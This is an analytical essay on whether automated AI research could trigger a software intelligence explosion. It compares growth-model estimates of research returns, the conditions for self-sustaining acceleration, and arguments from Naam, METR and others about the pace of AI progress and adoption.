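Whether ideas are getting harder to find depends on what we count. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times the original density. Measured by added density, each researcher now achieves well over a million times as much as in the early 1970s. It is not obvious why we should expect the same number of researchers to keep doubling density as it grows.

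This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but it matters less for AI forecasts. Each doubling of effective compute adds roughly the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so counting doublings is the right way to forecast how fast the index will rise.

### The growth model

Most forecasts of what happens after AI takes over AI research use a growth model from Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, made an early case of this kind. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

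growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, or roughly how efficient the algorithms are, and S is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1/3, the same effort brings progress half as fast once software is eight times as good.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort (r), is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

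Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because λ is then larger than β. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.5, β is 1/3. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time. If r is 0.7 instead, β is about 0.71 and each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

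| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23 months | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in all three cases, which would be an enormous change even over 11 years. A value of r below 1 rules out runaway growth, but progress can still be rapid for some time.

Moore's law shows that ideas can get harder to find while r is well above 1. At a decline of 6.8% a year, research productivity takes about 42 years to fall 18-fold, long enough for 21 doublings of chip density. Research effort grew 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings, so r was about 5. Chip progress still wasn't explosive, because people did the research, and doubling chip density doesn't double the number of people. The finding that ideas in AI are getting harder to find, which Garicano and Imas also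 report, therefore shows that β is above zero but doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

The value of r for chips also isn't directly comparable with the one we need for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bloom's measure of research effort is based on spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. If only labour grows, as in forecasts where the number of chips is fixed, r is lower.

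### Estimates of r for AI

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It uses the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compares the growth in papers with existing estimates of how fast software improved. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

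Chan and colleagues list wide 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and, for language models, 1.1 to 3.2. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. That idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. The measure of output is also poor, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that progress was steady.

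A second method uses OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers instead of paper counts. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as its share of spending suggests, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithms improved threefold a year over the same period, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on and which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would reduce the growth rate of total effort and so raise r.

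These values describe what happens when labour and compute grow together. If AI multiplies the labour but the company gets no more chips, research effort grows more slowly. If labour and compute are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of 1), we multiply r by labour's share of research effort. With a share of one-third, estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and progress would fade in all three fields.

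The answer is sensitive to that share. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, which would lower the figure for language models to about 1.05 and the lowest of the three estimates to 0.66. If labour replaces compute less well than this formula assumes, a fixed number of chips would eventually stop an explosion whatever the value of r. How well labour can replace compute therefore matters at least as much as how quickly ideas get harder to find.

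Estimates of r could be wrong for several other reasons. Growing training runs may have inflated past algorithmic progress, as Gundlach and Davidson discuss, so r could be lower once the runs stop growing. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Estimates also tend to measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the number of AI researchers they can run depends on how efficiently they can run a trained model.

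Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of old data. For example, a company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and count the useful improvements each group found. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about such experiments. It discusses a model in which research improvements are apples on a tree and AI can pick only those below a certain height, so extra AI workers soon strip the lower branches. The post argues that experiments over the next year or two would therefore probably find diminishing returns, even if an AI that could reach the whole tree would not face them.

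### Tenfold progress in 18 months

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if AI did all the research. Averaging across the three fields, they take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of software progress suggest, progress would be ten times as fast after nine doublings:

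4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The acceleration is much faster than in the earlier example with r at 1.5, even though r is slightly lower, because λ is higher. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli assumes that λ can't exceed 1. If λ is 0.7 and r stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months instead of 17.

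The potential size of an AI workforce makes a large acceleration easier to imagine. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

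The number of AI systems doing research could also grow quickly without new chips. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software caused the whole fall, the number of these AI researchers could grow 100-fold in eight months to two years. Cheaper hardware caused some of the fall, so the growth would take longer. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

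But 20 million researchers can't do 20 million times as much useful work as one. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the growth model for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The model doesn't limit how much research people can do at once, so it implies that a sudden, unlimited supply of researchers would bring unlimited progress almost immediately, even though they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

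In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite, a possibility he thinks people have neglected.

In Chan's calculation, software would double about every two weeks once progress was ten times as fast. A training run can take three months or more, long enough for about six such doublings. Unless companies found a way round this, the methods used to train each model would be badly out of date by the time it was ready. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or use better methods to shorten training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

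### If AI can do only some of the research

The calculation above starts after AI has taken over all the research. Tadepalli considers the period before that and separates two kinds of improvement. Better efficiency lets a company get more AI research out of the same chips, while better capability lets AI do tasks it couldn't do before. The simplest growth model treats these as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

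In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, people's tasks hold everything up. With unlimited AI labour, research could increase at most by this factor:

(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law, and an AI that can do 90% of the tasks makes research at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times as fast. With the same σ, an AI that can do half the tasks makes research at most about six times as fast. If AI instead becomes more capable but no more efficient, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

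Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, mainly from the growth of METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either value could be below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of the simulations.

The roughly even odds depend heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of about ten, so better measurements could tell us much more about which outcome is likely. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments and training. A shortage of compute for either would make self-sustaining acceleration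 less likely than 49%.

### A condition for self-sustaining growth

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that people can check while AI is still doing only part of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no more staff, chips or other outside inputs. This requires:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

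The first factor is r, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. It is set at 1 because algorithms have improved roughly threefold each year and research effort has grown at about the same rate. The third factor comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. It is about 6.5 when capability is measured in ECI points, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

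That leaves the middle factor, the amount by which one more ECI point increases research productivity. It has to be at least 15% for the gains to sustain themselves. Suppose that a company's best model gains one point and its research becomes 15% more productive. Its algorithms eventually become about 15% better, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one point. That second point leads to a third in the same way. If research became only 9% more productive, the first point would lead to a gain of about 0.6 of a point, then about 0.35, and the gains would shrink toward zero.

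The 9% is their estimate of what has happened so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers went from getting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that they got four times as much done. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was not yet strong enough.

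This estimate could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, and research also depends on compute. If labour and compute matter equally, four times as much labour only doubles research output, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

But the 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table uses several estimates cited in the paper and keeps the paper's assumption that research effort triples each year.

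| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But that estimate is from 2026, when research effort was probably growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

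### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but without a sudden jump to superintelligence.

Smith summarises his reasons. OpenAI's own data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. In September, Naam also saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

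Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues. Everyone in this debate accepts that research gets harder, and they disagree mainly about how much research a better AI produces. If the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger, each ECI point now leads to only another 0.1 or 0.2 of a point. With Cunningham's values for the other two factors, research productivity would then rise by 1.5 to 3% per point rather than 9%. Over the 16 points between the two Claude models, research output would have grown 1.3- to 1.6-fold, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain.

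Naam's premise is reasonable for the period he wrote about. METR's spring survey of technical workers suggested a smaller benefit, and engineers' impressions are weak evidence for a fourfold gain.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks the benefit of better AI is about to jump. AI went from struggling with arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years, and Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because models can check their results and practise thousands of times. They could also find many easy improvements by being persistent and connecting ideas from different fields. But testing most AI research ideas requires chips, while a mathematician can often check a proof on an ordinary computer. Easy improvements also run out, so they could cause a burst of fast progress without making the loop self-sustaining.

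### What the acceleration at Anthropic implies

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. This contradicts Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least for one company. It doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic was still getting more chips and staff.

A weak feedback loop also speeds up progress. Suppose growth in staff and chips adds one ECI point, and each point leads to another k points. If k is below 1, the gains add up as they did for Yudkowsky's self-improving compiler, to a total of 1/(1 − k) points.

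| Extra points from each ECI point (k) | Long-run speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times as fast |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Naam's figures imply that AI would eventually speed up progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, as METR guessed, it sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. In that case, k would be about 0.4 and the loop would have to become about 2.5 times stronger. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers, k would be about 0.25 and the loop would have to become four times stronger, which is close to Naam's range.

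METR's result therefore suggests that Naam underestimated the loop, at least at Anthropic, although it is still well below what self-sustaining growth requires. But the calculation assumes that k has been constant for some time. Research output may jump once when a company starts using coding agents, which would speed up progress for a while even if k is small and make the loop look stronger than it is. If k has been rising, the full effect of the latest models may not have appeared yet.

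The table also shows that a small increase in k matters more when k is already high. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the pace, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the pace. Progress could therefore look fairly normal until shortly before it became extremely fast. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025, superforecasters saw an 8% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experts saw a 20% chance. If AI alone caused that tripling, k would have to be about 0.67.

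### Fast algorithms and slow organisations

AI might speed up only some kinds of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part limits overall progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's computing power, using the rest can at most double its speed.

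AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses, many of which are easy to test and practise. An AI company's models might then improve enormously at mathematics and programming but remain mediocre at running a business.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify the answer and more open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can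 do.

Their claim about effects could be true whatever the value of r, because organisations can be slow to adopt even software that improves quickly. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, provides some evidence of such a delay. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

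If organisations are slow to adopt AI, they could also slow its development, because AI companies need income to buy chips. So far this effect seems weak, because investors expecting later profits have funded most of the spending. Local politics may matter sooner, since opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

However, some of AI's effects wouldn't have to wait for organisations to change. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps people design both viruses and vaccines. Somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person, but a virus spreads by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The two groups largely agree on this point but differ over how much time there may be to build that resilience.
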